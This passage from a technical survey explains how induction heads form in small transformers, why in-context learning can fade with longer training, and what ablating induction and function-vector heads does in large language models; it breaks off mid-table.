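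The calculation also predicts that the first layer will learn to look back some distances that serve no purpose. Take a chain with two symbols that repeats the current symbol with probability a, and let λ = 2a − 1. Once the second layer matches identical symbols, the gradient for looking back d positions is roughly proportional to the average of λ^(d+1) over the training chains. If λ is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.083 for d = 1, 0.0125 for d = 3, and zero for d = 2 and d = 4. The first layer should therefore learn to look back one position most strongly, but also three and five positions, which doesn't help with the task. Edelman and colleagues found this alternating pattern in real transformers shortly before the final drop in the loss. Nobody would otherwise expect the pattern, so it is good evidence that the reduced model captures part of what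 happens in the full one.

The reduced model spends little or no time at the single-count stage, so it doesn't fully explain the long plateau. Edelman and colleagues also proved that two gradient steps can reach the pair-count solution, but to do so they switched the training data to especially informative chains between the steps and used weight decay strong enough to erase the previous weights.

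### Stored pairs and pairs from the context

In these experiments, all useful information is in the context. Language also has many stable pairs, such as "Barack" and "Obama", that a model can store in its weights. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had already combined both kinds of information. It used sequences of 256 characters generated from the pair statistics of Shakespeare's text, except after a few "trigger" characters. In one sequence, "b" might follow every "a" and "s" every "t", while other sequences would have different pairs.

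A two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99% accuracy when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% when the triggers varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%. With fixed triggers, the induction head responded only to those characters, so its weights had stored the triggers. With varying triggers, it responded to every repeated character, and the model had to select either the character found in the context or a prediction from its stored statistics.

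Bietti and colleagues describe a weight matrix as an associative memory, a store of pairs of vectors. To store the pairs "a" → "b" and "t" → "s", one can set

W = v_b u_a^T + v_s u_t^T

where u stands for an input vector and v for an output vector. Multiplying W by u_t gives v_s plus a small error, provided that u_a and u_t are nearly perpendicular. Random vectors with many dimensions usually are. With the 128 dimensions used in most of these experiments, the typical overlap is about 0.09, compared with 1 for a vector with itself. Training builds such a store naturally. Each step of gradient descent strengthens a pair in proportion to how much the network underestimates the second item after the first.

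The induction circuit needs three of these stores. The first layer's attention pairs each position with the previous one. The second layer's attention pairs each character with the form the first layer gives it. The output matrix pairs each character the head retrieves with a prediction of that same character. A fourth store, in a separate feed-forward layer, holds the Shakespeare statistics.

Bietti and colleagues knew what each store should contain, so they could measure how much of it the network had learned. The network learned the Shakespeare statistics first. To find the order in which it learned the parts of the circuit, they trained it without the feed-forward layer and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained. The output matrix could learn on its own, even with attention spread evenly, because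 the right answer is always somewhere in the context. Matching in the second layer was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first layer was to learn with the second frozen.

This order agrees with the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which supplying label copying removed most of the plateau. It also agrees with the calculation by Edelman and colleagues, although their evidence that the second layer learns first was less clear in full transformers than in their reduced model.

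In-context learning was slower when the data had fewer triggers or only rare ones, which Bietti and colleagues attribute to slow learning in the output matrix. It was also slower when the triggers varied, probably because the attention matrices then had more pairs to store.

### Recovering which position matters

Bietti and colleagues showed that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each of the three matrices can produce an induction head. They assumed unlimited data and took the steps in a convenient order. Nichani and colleagues proved a stronger result, which covers training until the loss is close to its minimum.

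In their task, each symbol depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. The parents are the same in every sequence, but each sequence has a new table of probabilities. In an ordinary Markov chain, the parent is the previous position, so finding the parents means learning a previous-token head. In a list of examples like those of Garg and colleagues, the parent of each y is the x before it. By the theorem, after training on sequences of length T, each position with a parent puts all but about 1/T of its first-layer attention on that parent.

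The proof uses the fact that the gradient for each pair of positions reflects how closely their symbols are related. The gradient is largest for a symbol and its parent, because other earlier positions either influence the symbol only through the parent or share a common source with it. In the symmetric two-symbol chain above, the relevant quantity is again the average of λ^(d+1), which is largest at d = 1.

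Nichani and colleagues also proved that the trained network predicts well for tables unlike those in training, as long as no probability is too close to zero. The network has therefore learned a general method for estimating the table.

*Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to symbols with several parents and to first layers with several heads. In their model, each head copies a symbol from a different distance. A feed-forward layer then selects which distances to use, and the second layer attends to earlier places where all the selected symbols match.

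Using more symbols makes a match more informative but also rarer. With ten equally common symbols and a context of 1,000, one would expect about 100 matches on one symbol, 10 on two and 1 on three. Training balances these effects. When all combinations of symbols are equally common, it selects the set of distances S with the highest value of

log I(S) − |S| log k

where I(S) measures how informative those positions are about the next symbol, |S| is their number and k is the number of symbols. With ten symbols, an extra position must make the set more than ten times as informative to be worth including. The network may therefore ignore some true parents. This also gives a possible reason why some induction heads in Redwood Research's two-layer models matched on two preceding tokens while exact matches on one token explained most of their effect.

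### How far the proofs are from ordinary training

Ordinary training starts all weights at small random values and updates them together, using limited batches of data. The proofs simplify this process in different ways.

| Result | In place from the start | What training adds, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Random embeddings and value matrices, which stay frozen | Output matrix, second-layer attention, first-layer attention |
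| Edelman and colleagues | Copying; equal weights in both layers | Matching, then looking back one position |
| Nichani and colleagues | Copying and weak matching of identical symbols | First-layer attention, then stronger matching |
| Chen and colleagues | Copying, very weak matching, and heads that favour different positions | Selection of positions, sharper first-layer attention, stronger matching |

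In their proof, Nichani and colleagues keep only the weights they had found to matter in trained transformers, and they train the first layer to completion before the second. They start the second layer with a small preference for identical symbols. Edelman and colleagues found that the second layer has to learn this preference before the first layer can make progress. Nichani and colleagues also assume long sequences, a final symbol drawn at random, and gradients computed over the entire data distribution.

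Chen and colleagues make an even stronger assumption about the starting point. With three heads, their condition requires each head to start with about 99% of its attention on a single position, different for each head. The previous-token head is therefore almost complete before training begins, although they describe the assumption as slightly breaking the symmetry between heads. Their theorem explains how a network selects among such heads and learns to use them, but it explains much less about how the heads form.

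The proofs differ on which layer learns first largely because of these starting conditions and the order in which each proof trains the parts. They therefore cannot establish which layer learns first in ordinary training. The freezing experiments are better evidence for that.

Nichani and colleagues also found the same final structure for several patterns of parents when they trained two-layer networks without fixing most of the weights at zero. Chen and colleagues say they separated the stages mainly to simplify the analysis, and they report similar results when all weights train together. They expect the stages to separate naturally because the parts of the model learn at very different speeds.

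In November 2025, Muşat and colleagues still described the exact course of standard training as elusive. They analyzed a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all change together, but the weights start at exactly zero and the gradients are computed over the full data distribution. To derive how long an induction head takes to form, they had to reduce the model further, to three trainable parameters.

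## In-context learning that fades with more training (2023–2026)

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning often disappears again if training continues long after it emerges, an effect called transience. Until then, most researchers had treated the ability as permanent once learned. Studies of how induction circuits form usually stop once the network has learned to use its context.

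### Training past the usual stopping point

The experiment used the Omniglot task of Chan and colleagues, with settings that strongly favour in-context learning. The task used 1,600 characters, and every training sequence was bursty, so the network could always copy the label from the context or recall it from its weights. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 training steps, while Singh and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers for up to 50 million.

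Accuracy on the in-context learning test, which again used randomly assigned labels, peaked after the point where the earlier work had stopped training, then declined. Meanwhile, accuracy on the in-weights learning test rose slowly from a very low level, and the training loss kept falling.

Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade somewhat when part of the training data had no matching character in the context, so the network had to memorise labels to do well. In the longer runs, the context was always enough to solve the task, but in-context learning still faded. Repeated training sequences cannot explain this, because a run of 50 million steps uses 1.6 billion sequences out of roughly 10^27 possible ones.

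Developers often train small language models far longer than would be efficient if training were the only expense, because small models are cheap to run. The practical worry was that such a model could lose in-context learning without any sign of it in the training loss.

### What delays the fading

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data to see what affected the decline.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
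|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as steep |
| More images per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Steeper |
| More characters, from 1,600 to 12,800 | Higher | Slower |
| Unequal frequencies, with a Zipf exponent of 1 | Much later | Slow |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |
| A moderate penalty on large weights | Maintained | None within the runs |

With a Zipf exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. When the team replaced the Omniglot character images with clusters of token embeddings from LLaMA language models, in-context learning faded in all eight datasets, and sooner than with the images.

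The most effective remedy for the fading was L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Its success suggests that copying from the context needs smaller weights than memorising does. But networks with this penalty did little in-weights learning, and in-context learning faded again when the penalty was too strong.

In-context learning still faded when the team penalised only the attention layers' weights, but it faded less when they penalised the weights of the perceptrons or the image encoder. This fits earlier evidence that perceptrons store much of what a transformer memorises. Singh and colleagues suggested that the two strategies compete for room in the residual stream, which would explain why wider networks kept in-context learning for longer.

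To test whether wider networks are better at in-context learning, the team also trained networks on data that allowed only one of the strategies. Extra width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning. Reduced competition is therefore a reasonable explanation, though the evidence is indirect.

Competition alone doesn't explain why in-weights learning eventually replaces in-context learning. Singh and colleagues conjectured that matching is always slightly imperfect, because softmax never puts all of the attention on one position. Relying less on the context would then still lower the loss, even when accuracy is perfect.

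### A race between memorising and copying

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a transformer with one attention layer and a perceptron. Each token contained both an item and its label, so the network needed neither a previous-token head nor an induction head. The items were K random vectors, each with one of two fixed labels. The context held 100 labelled items, including an exact copy of the query.

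With far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorised the labels and never learned to use the context, whereas with far more it learned in context. Nguyen and Reddy showed that this depended on how fast the network learned, not on whether it ran out of room to memorise.

Their simplified model adds two logits. One comes from the perceptron, which sees only the query. The other comes from the attention head, which has a matching strength β and a copying strength w. Early in training, these strengths change at the rates

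rate of w = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

rate of β = (c/N) w e^β

where N is the context length, c is the average probability that the perceptron gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. As the perceptron memorises, c falls and both rates fall with it. If the perceptron finishes first, little error remains to teach the head anything.

The time the head needs grows in proportion to N. In separate experiments, the time the perceptron needed to memorise grew as K^0.7. The threshold number of items should therefore grow as N^(1/0.7), or about N^1.43, and the measured exponent was 1.41. Doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. The theory also explains why runs near the threshold either learned in context fairly early or not at all, depending on their starting weights.

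After the head has learned to copy, little error remains for the perceptron either, so memorising slows dramatically but does not stop. Suppose training also penalises the copying strength by λw²/2. The strength then settles where

w e^w = m/λ

and m measures what the perceptron has yet to memorise. It is 1 if the perceptron knows nothing and approaches 0 as it memorises all the labels. With λ = 0.001, the formula gives the following values. The last column assumes that the head attends only to the matching item and that the perceptron favours neither label for a new item.

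| Left to memorise, m | Copying strength, w | Probability of the right label for a new item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

The decline is gradual because the perceptron has to memorise very thoroughly before copying stops being worth its cost.

Without the penalty, w continues to grow and in-context learning persists. In the experiments, too, fading required a heavier penalty on the attention head than on the perceptron. On Omniglot, however, in-context learning faded without any penalty. Nguyen and Reddy suggested that the effects of penalizing all weights are hard to disentangle in larger networks, but this doesn't explain fading with no penalty.

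### Four algorithms on a fixed set of Markov chains

Edelman and colleagues used a new Markov chain for every training sequence. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) instead drew all sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols. Their two-layer transformers could then predict the next symbol in four ways.

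| | Using counts of single symbols | Using counts of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating from the context | Predict the symbols that are common in the sequence | Predict what usually followed the current symbol |
| Retrieving a known chain | Find training chains with similar symbol frequencies and use their tables | Find training chains with similar transitions and use their tables |

The top right entry is the rule that a statistical induction head computes, and it also works on new chains. The bottom right entry works best on the training chains, because identifying a known chain takes much less evidence than estimating an unknown one. If two chains are equally common and a sequence contains ten transitions that are each twice as likely under the first, the first chain is 1,024 times as probable as the second, but ten transitions are far too few to estimate a transition table with 100 entries.

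Park and colleagues used two tests to tell these methods apart. First, they shuffled the context, which destroys information about pairs but leaves the single counts unchanged. Then, to detect retrieval, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random chains.

With 128 training chains, errors on both known and new chains dropped after about 600 steps, as an induction head formed. The error then rose again only on new chains. Networks trained on 64 chains first used single counts, then pair counts, and after about 1,000 steps slowly moved to retrieval based on pairs.

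The team reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly with a weighted average of the four methods. They fitted the weights using only the training chains, and the same weights then predicted how performance on new chains would rise and fall. This is good evidence that fading reflects a gradual shift towards retrieval. But the average describes only the network's output, so it does not establish that four separate circuits compete inside the network. The team also found preliminary evidence about the mechanism. They could reconstruct the training chains' tables from the perceptrons' neurons during retrieval, but not while the network relied on pair counts.

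Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits by cutting one connection at a time and measuring the effect on the predictions. Their two-layer transformers estimated pair counts with an induction circuit, as expected. For retrieval based on pairs, the first layer also attended to the previous symbol, but the second layer spread its attention widely over the sequence to summarise which chain had produced it. Later parts of the network combined this summary with the current symbol to look up the memorised probabilities. So when in-context learning fades in these networks, the first layer keeps its main role and the second layer stops matching symbols.

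Gibson and colleagues distinguish two thresholds in the number of chains, K. Below the first threshold, K₁, the network memorises the chains before an induction circuit forms. This is a race, as in the one-layer network of Nguyen and Reddy. Between K₁ and the second threshold, K₂, the induction circuit forms first but the network later switches to retrieval. The time between the two events grows approximately as

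1/(K₂ − K)²

so halving the distance to K₂ makes in-context learning last about four times as long.

Above K₂, the network seems unable to store and retrieve the chains reliably, and Gibson and colleagues expect it to use pair counts indefinitely. On this account, speed determines whether in-context learning appears, and capacity determines whether it lasts. The claim about capacity depends on extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that an ability never fades.

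### A strategy that takes only the labels from the context

The Markov-chain networks replaced one use of the context with another. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found something similar with Omniglot in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They used a two-layer attention-only transformer, 12,800 characters, and contexts with only two labelled images. After in-context learning faded, the network used knowledge stored in its weights to choose between the two labels in the context, rather than recalling a label from its weights alone. It ignored which image each label was next to. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

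Suppose character X always has the label 24 in training, and Y always has 25. The query is X, and Z is another character.

| Context | Matching the image and copying its label | Choosing a familiar label from the context | Recalling the label without the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| X 0, Y 1 | 0 | Guess | 24 |
| Y 24, Z 31 | Guess | 24 | 24 |
| X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |
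| Y 25, Z 31 | Guess | Guess | 24 |

The fourth row shows which strategy dominates when both are present. The network chose 25 at first and 24 much later. Both strategies were active between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By the end, the network chose correctly between the two labels in 98.7% of cases like the third row. In cases like the last row, its accuracy was 0.08%, even after a run 16 times as long.

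The second layer hardly changed during this transition. In both strategies, its heads attended to a label and copied it. In the first layer, heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The second layer therefore lacked information about the preceding image and could no longer match that image to the query.

Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different stages of training. When they paired the second layer from the end of training with the first layer from an earlier stage, the network behaved as it had at that earlier stage. When they fixed the first layer at an earlier stage while the second continued to change, the network's behaviour stayed almost the same. This comparison worked once the second layer had first formed.

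### How the later strategy helps the earlier one

This sharing may explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though another strategy eventually replaces it. In-context learning appeared quickly in the original task, where stored labels also helped, but the network got stuck on a long plateau when the team randomised the labels in every sequence so that only matching could solve the task. The stuck network also learned quickly once it was given the fully trained second layer from the original task.

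To test whether that second layer was useful only because it had once been part of an induction circuit, the team took second layers from a network trained on data that matching could not solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still enabled in-context learning. Earlier and later ones did not, probably because the early layers were undeveloped and the late ones too specialised. Once the label-choosing strategy had fully formed, switching to the original data no longer produced in-context learning.

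The label-choosing strategy can develop without help from in-context learning. When the researchers prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but the strategy developed almost as usual.

They summarised these interactions in a small model that extends the product losses used to explain sudden onset. With single numbers in place of the vectors they used, it is

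loss = [(1 − abc)² + μ] (1 − dbc)² + α a²d²

The product abc represents in-context learning, and dbc represents the strategy that replaces it. Both products include b and c, which represent the second layer, so progress on one helps the other. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, which represent the two roles of the first layer. In the full model, d has more entries than a and takes longer to learn.

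If μ is greater than zero, only the second strategy can bring the loss to zero, so a grows first and later disappears. If μ is zero, either strategy can do so, and the network should learn the faster one and keep it. To test this, the team made the matching image in the context identical to the query, because different Omniglot images of the same character are harder to match. In-context learning then persisted in the small network. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer like those from 2023, although it had not faded completely in the ordinary comparison run either.

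The result supports the earlier conjecture that imperfect matching makes the network stop using the context. It also probably explains the conflicting findings on weight penalties. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contained an exact copy of the query, so copying had no disadvantage until the penalty created one. In the original Omniglot task, the context images differed from the query, and copying was already at a disadvantage without a penalty.

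### Fit and complexity

The explanations so far depend on the parts of a particular network. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives a more general account that does not use the network's weights. Like Raventós and colleagues, it compares a memorising predictor, limited to the training tasks, with a generalising one. The memorising predictor usually has the lower training loss but is more complex, because it has to store the tasks. The formula for a network's preference is

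log odds of memorising = γ n^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC

where n is the amount of training, ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔC is its extra complexity. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with training, and fading occurs when the two are equal:

n = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

More tasks increase ΔC because there is more to store, and reduce ΔL because the predictors become more alike. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC and halving ΔL would make the time to fading 16 times as long. The time to fading should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks, as it did in experiments where networks predicted draws from urns of coloured balls.

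The researchers estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and stored data, then fitted only three constants across 11 training runs. The formula predicted the networks' behaviour very well on urn, regression and classification tasks, including in conditions they had not used for fitting. For regression, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 means a perfect prediction.

This account also casts doubt on the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported, beyond which more training only brought a network closer to ridge regression. In the urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising, so an ability that lasts a long time can look permanent. The formula does allow the ability to be permanent in the limit, since the time to fading goes to infinity as ΔL goes to zero.

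A close fit doesn't show what the network computes internally, and the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to what is difficult for a transformer. The formula also assumes that networks are biased toward simpler solutions.

### Fading without circuits

In November 2026, Turnbull and Simon's *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derived the fading of in-context learning for kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model that combines fixed features of the input. It has no attention heads and cannot form circuits during training. They applied it to the regression task of Raventós and colleagues.

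With more training data, the model learns increasingly complicated polynomials of the prompt. It starts with the average of the training tasks. It then learns a term of degree three,

Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

where x_q is the query. This is the same expression that von Oswald and colleagues obtained from one step of gradient descent, and it works reasonably well on new tasks. The terms of higher degree encode the peculiarities of the training tasks and pull predictions towards them. The general solution is therefore an unfinished version of the memorised one, and the model loses it by continuing to learn.

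Networks with random fixed features went through these stages. In one experiment, the error on new tasks was lowest after about a million samples and was rising again after 10 million.

In this theory, the number of training tasks matters less than how closely their distribution resembles a normal one. One measure of the difference is the fourth cumulant, which is zero for a normal distribution. For a single random variable with mean zero, it is the average fourth power minus three times the square of the variance. If half of the tasks are +1 and half are −1, the mean is 0, the variance is 1 and the fourth cumulant is −2. A model that has learned only the mean and variance cannot distinguish these tasks from normally distributed ones with the same mean and variance.

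Turnbull and Simon tested this prediction on 12-layer transformers, which do learn their own features. Each network trained on a set of 256 tasks, and all the sets had the same mean and variance. With an ordinary random set, the transformer generalised first and then memorised. With a symmetric set whose fourth cumulant was zero, it kept generalising until the end of the run. Reducing the fourth cumulant to 30% of its original value gave an intermediate result.

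This is strong evidence that the arrangement of the tasks matters as well as their number. It is also a useful test of the complexity-based account. All the sets contain the same number of tasks, so the memorising predictor should need about as much storage for each, and any explanation in terms of ΔL and ΔC would have to rely mainly on differences in loss. However, the theory covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs, and Turnbull and Simon leave other tasks and natural language to future work.

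### Which explanations survive

These accounts agree that a network first learns a general strategy, because it is faster or simpler to learn, and then replaces it with one that fits the training data better. They also agree that a larger variety of tasks usually delays the replacement. They differ mostly on what makes the first strategy faster to learn and what the two strategies share.

Fading does not require competition with an induction circuit, because it also occurs in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer network, which has no induction heads, and in networks with fixed features, which have no attention. It does not require shared parts either, since it occurs in Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model, where memorising and copying are completely separate. In the two-layer Omniglot network, however, the exchange of layers is direct evidence that the strategies share parts and that this sharing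 affects when in-context learning appears.

The part they share depends on the task. The Omniglot network keeps its second layer and changes the first, while the Markov-chain networks change the second layer and still attend to the previous symbol in the first. We therefore can't tell which head has changed just from knowing that a model has lost in-context learning.

The effect of width remains unclear. Wider embeddings delayed fading on Omniglot. On Markov chains, quadrupling the embedding width favoured memorising, and networks needed 16 times as many chains before they relied on pair counts. Wider perceptrons also increased memorising in the urn experiments. Extra width may reduce competition between strategies but also make memorising easier, and the balance may depend on the task. No experiment has varied both task and width in a way that would settle this.

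The small networks also differ in how they behave after very long training. When Singh and colleagues added perceptrons to their two-layer Omniglot network and used only five images per character, in-context learning disappeared and later returned. They therefore avoided claims about the final state of networks with perceptrons, and nearly all language models have them.

### Evidence from large language models

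In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented the effect in large language models. They suggested that natural language might delay it, because language has many different words, most of them rare. Their experiments with LLaMA embeddings used them as inputs to small transformers and did not test whether LLaMA itself loses in-context learning.

Olsson and colleagues found that their language models' in-context learning score stayed level after the phase change. This rules out a large loss, in their runs, of the kind of in-context learning that the score measures. However, a model could keep the same score while becoming less likely to adopt a new label from a prompt.

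Xu's measurements showed that individual heads are less stable than the score, and induction heads also weakened late in a separate 1-billion-parameter training run. But a model can lose particular heads and still learn in context.

In the closest parallel, models that Malu and colleagues fine-tuned with random examples gradually stopped using the context. Those examples did little to help the models predict the answer, whereas the context in the Omniglot experiments always contained the answer.

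None of these measurements tests whether a model uses a label given in the prompt or a conflicting label stored in its weights. That test revealed fading most clearly in small networks.

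## Copying heads and task heads in trained language models (2024–2025)

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are responsible for few-shot learning in large models, but they had removed heads only from small ones. From 2024 onward, several groups tested this proposal by removing heads from trained language models with billions of parameters. Whether it holds depends on the task and on which of the two senses of in-context learning one measures.

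### Removing induction heads from large models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and ablated the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average over other text. For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

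Most of their tasks used artificial patterns that a model must infer from the prompt. In one, the label is "Foo" if a four-letter sequence alternates between two letters, such as "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, "Foo" marks a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The table gives percent accuracy with ten examples, where guessing gives 50%.

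| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 96.3 |

In the word-pair task, the model had to match categories because literal matching was not enough. For example, if the query was "mango shark", the prompt never included "mango monkey".

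The effect also appeared in standard language tasks, where Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama-3-8B judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. In sentiment classification, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. A hate-speech task was an exception.

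These results are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot classification. However, the correct label is normally somewhere in such a prompt, so a model can copy it once it finds a similar example. A head that scores well on repeated random tokens may also have other functions, which ablation would remove as well. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that other mechanisms could contribute.

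### Heads that carry the task

Copying doesn't help with a prompt such as "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Egypt:", because "Cairo" is not in it. Researchers call such tasks abstractive, and tasks whose answer is in the prompt extractive. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell the model which task the examples show. Their method has four steps:

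1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run it on prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer reveal the task.
3. During a shuffled run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect.

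If the probability of "Cairo" is 0.05 with shuffled examples and 0.15 after the replacement, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.10. The heads that pass this test are function-vector heads. The function vector for a task t is the sum of their average outputs:

v_t = Σ_h ā_h(t)

where ā_h(t) is the average output of head h from step 1. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads.

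They then added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy in percent on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation. It covers only questions the model could answer when given ten proper examples.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
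|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector also works in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the rate at which GPT-J gave an antonym from 1.5% to 55%.

The vector contains information about the task beyond which answers are likely. When decoded directly into tokens, the vector for capitals does favour likely answers such as "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether this explains the vector's effect, Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 tokens as the originals, to the same degree. For antonyms, accuracy was 4.8% with the substitute and 48.2% with the original.

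A function vector does not carry out the task by itself. Adding it in late layers has little effect, which suggests that later parts of the model have to act on it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) provides more direct evidence from Gemma 2-2B, on sequences whose third item repeats the first. Adding the vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86%, but accuracy fell to 13% when the researchers also disabled nine heads that retrieve the answer.

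Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as an induction head might, but not all of them match prefixes on other repeated text. They can also have opposite effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers", and the cancellers have a suppressive effect.

### Separating the effects of the two groups

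Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They defined each group as the top 2% of heads by the corresponding score. The groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. The scores were still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads.

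This correlation makes ordinary ablations misleading, since removing the top induction heads may also remove some of the best function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the ablations without removing any head that belonged to both groups. In Pythia-6.9B, each group contains about 20 of the model's 1,024 heads. If three heads belong to both groups, ablating 20 induction heads means skipping those three and removing the next three on the list. The same rule applies when removing function-vector heads.

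They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Without the exclusion rule, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads still lowered it more than removing random heads. With the rule, removing induction heads had about as little effect as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either group had a similar effect.

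Yin and Steinhardt conclude that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with effects that came mostly from heads that act as both induction heads and task heads. This is plausible, but the exclusion rule leaves these heads intact, so it can't show which of their functions matters.

In an earlier experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the induction heads in place and only stopped tokens from attending to the tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. On the letter task, doing this in the top 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 65.3%, almost as much as removing the heads did. However, the blocked connections include those from the final colon to the labels that followed earlier colons. Function-vector heads also attend to these labels, so this experiment doesn't separate the two functions either.

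The tasks also differ. Of the 45 tasks that Yin and Steinhardt used to find and test heads, 32 were abstractive, whereas Crosbie and Shutova used classification tasks with a few fixed labels. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how useful copying is for each set of tasks.

### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the in-context learning score on ordinary text, using the same exclusion rule, and found the opposite pattern. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

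One reason for the disagreement is that ordinary text is repetitive. In the training data of *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of adjacent tokens that had already occurred in the same context. An induction head can help predict all of these tokens, especially late in a text. Few-shot tests on abstractive tasks contain far fewer repeated pairs.

The score also misses any damage that is equal at both of its positions, and removing function-vector heads seems to do roughly this kind of damage. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), removing function-vector heads did more harm early in a text, after the first few tokens, and the harm then largely levelled off, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. The study also confirmed the split between the two measures in three models: an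 ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that ran its layers repeatedly. Few-shot learning relied more on induction heads in the last two than in the ordinary model, but function-vector heads mattered more in all three.

The 2022 results about the score are therefore compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results about few-shot accuracy.

### Copying words and meanings

Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads in large models copy more than literal tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tested this in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using words that span several tokens. Llama 2, for example, splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to copy the word, token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the model has probably assembled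 the whole word's meaning.

To find concept heads, the researchers checked whether a head's output, taken just before a word begins, raised the probability of the word's second token. A head that copies one token at a time should not raise it. Few heads scored highly on both this test and a test for copying random tokens.

The team then removed each group while the models completed lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, the effects were nearly opposite:

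| Task | Token induction heads removed | Concept induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little change |
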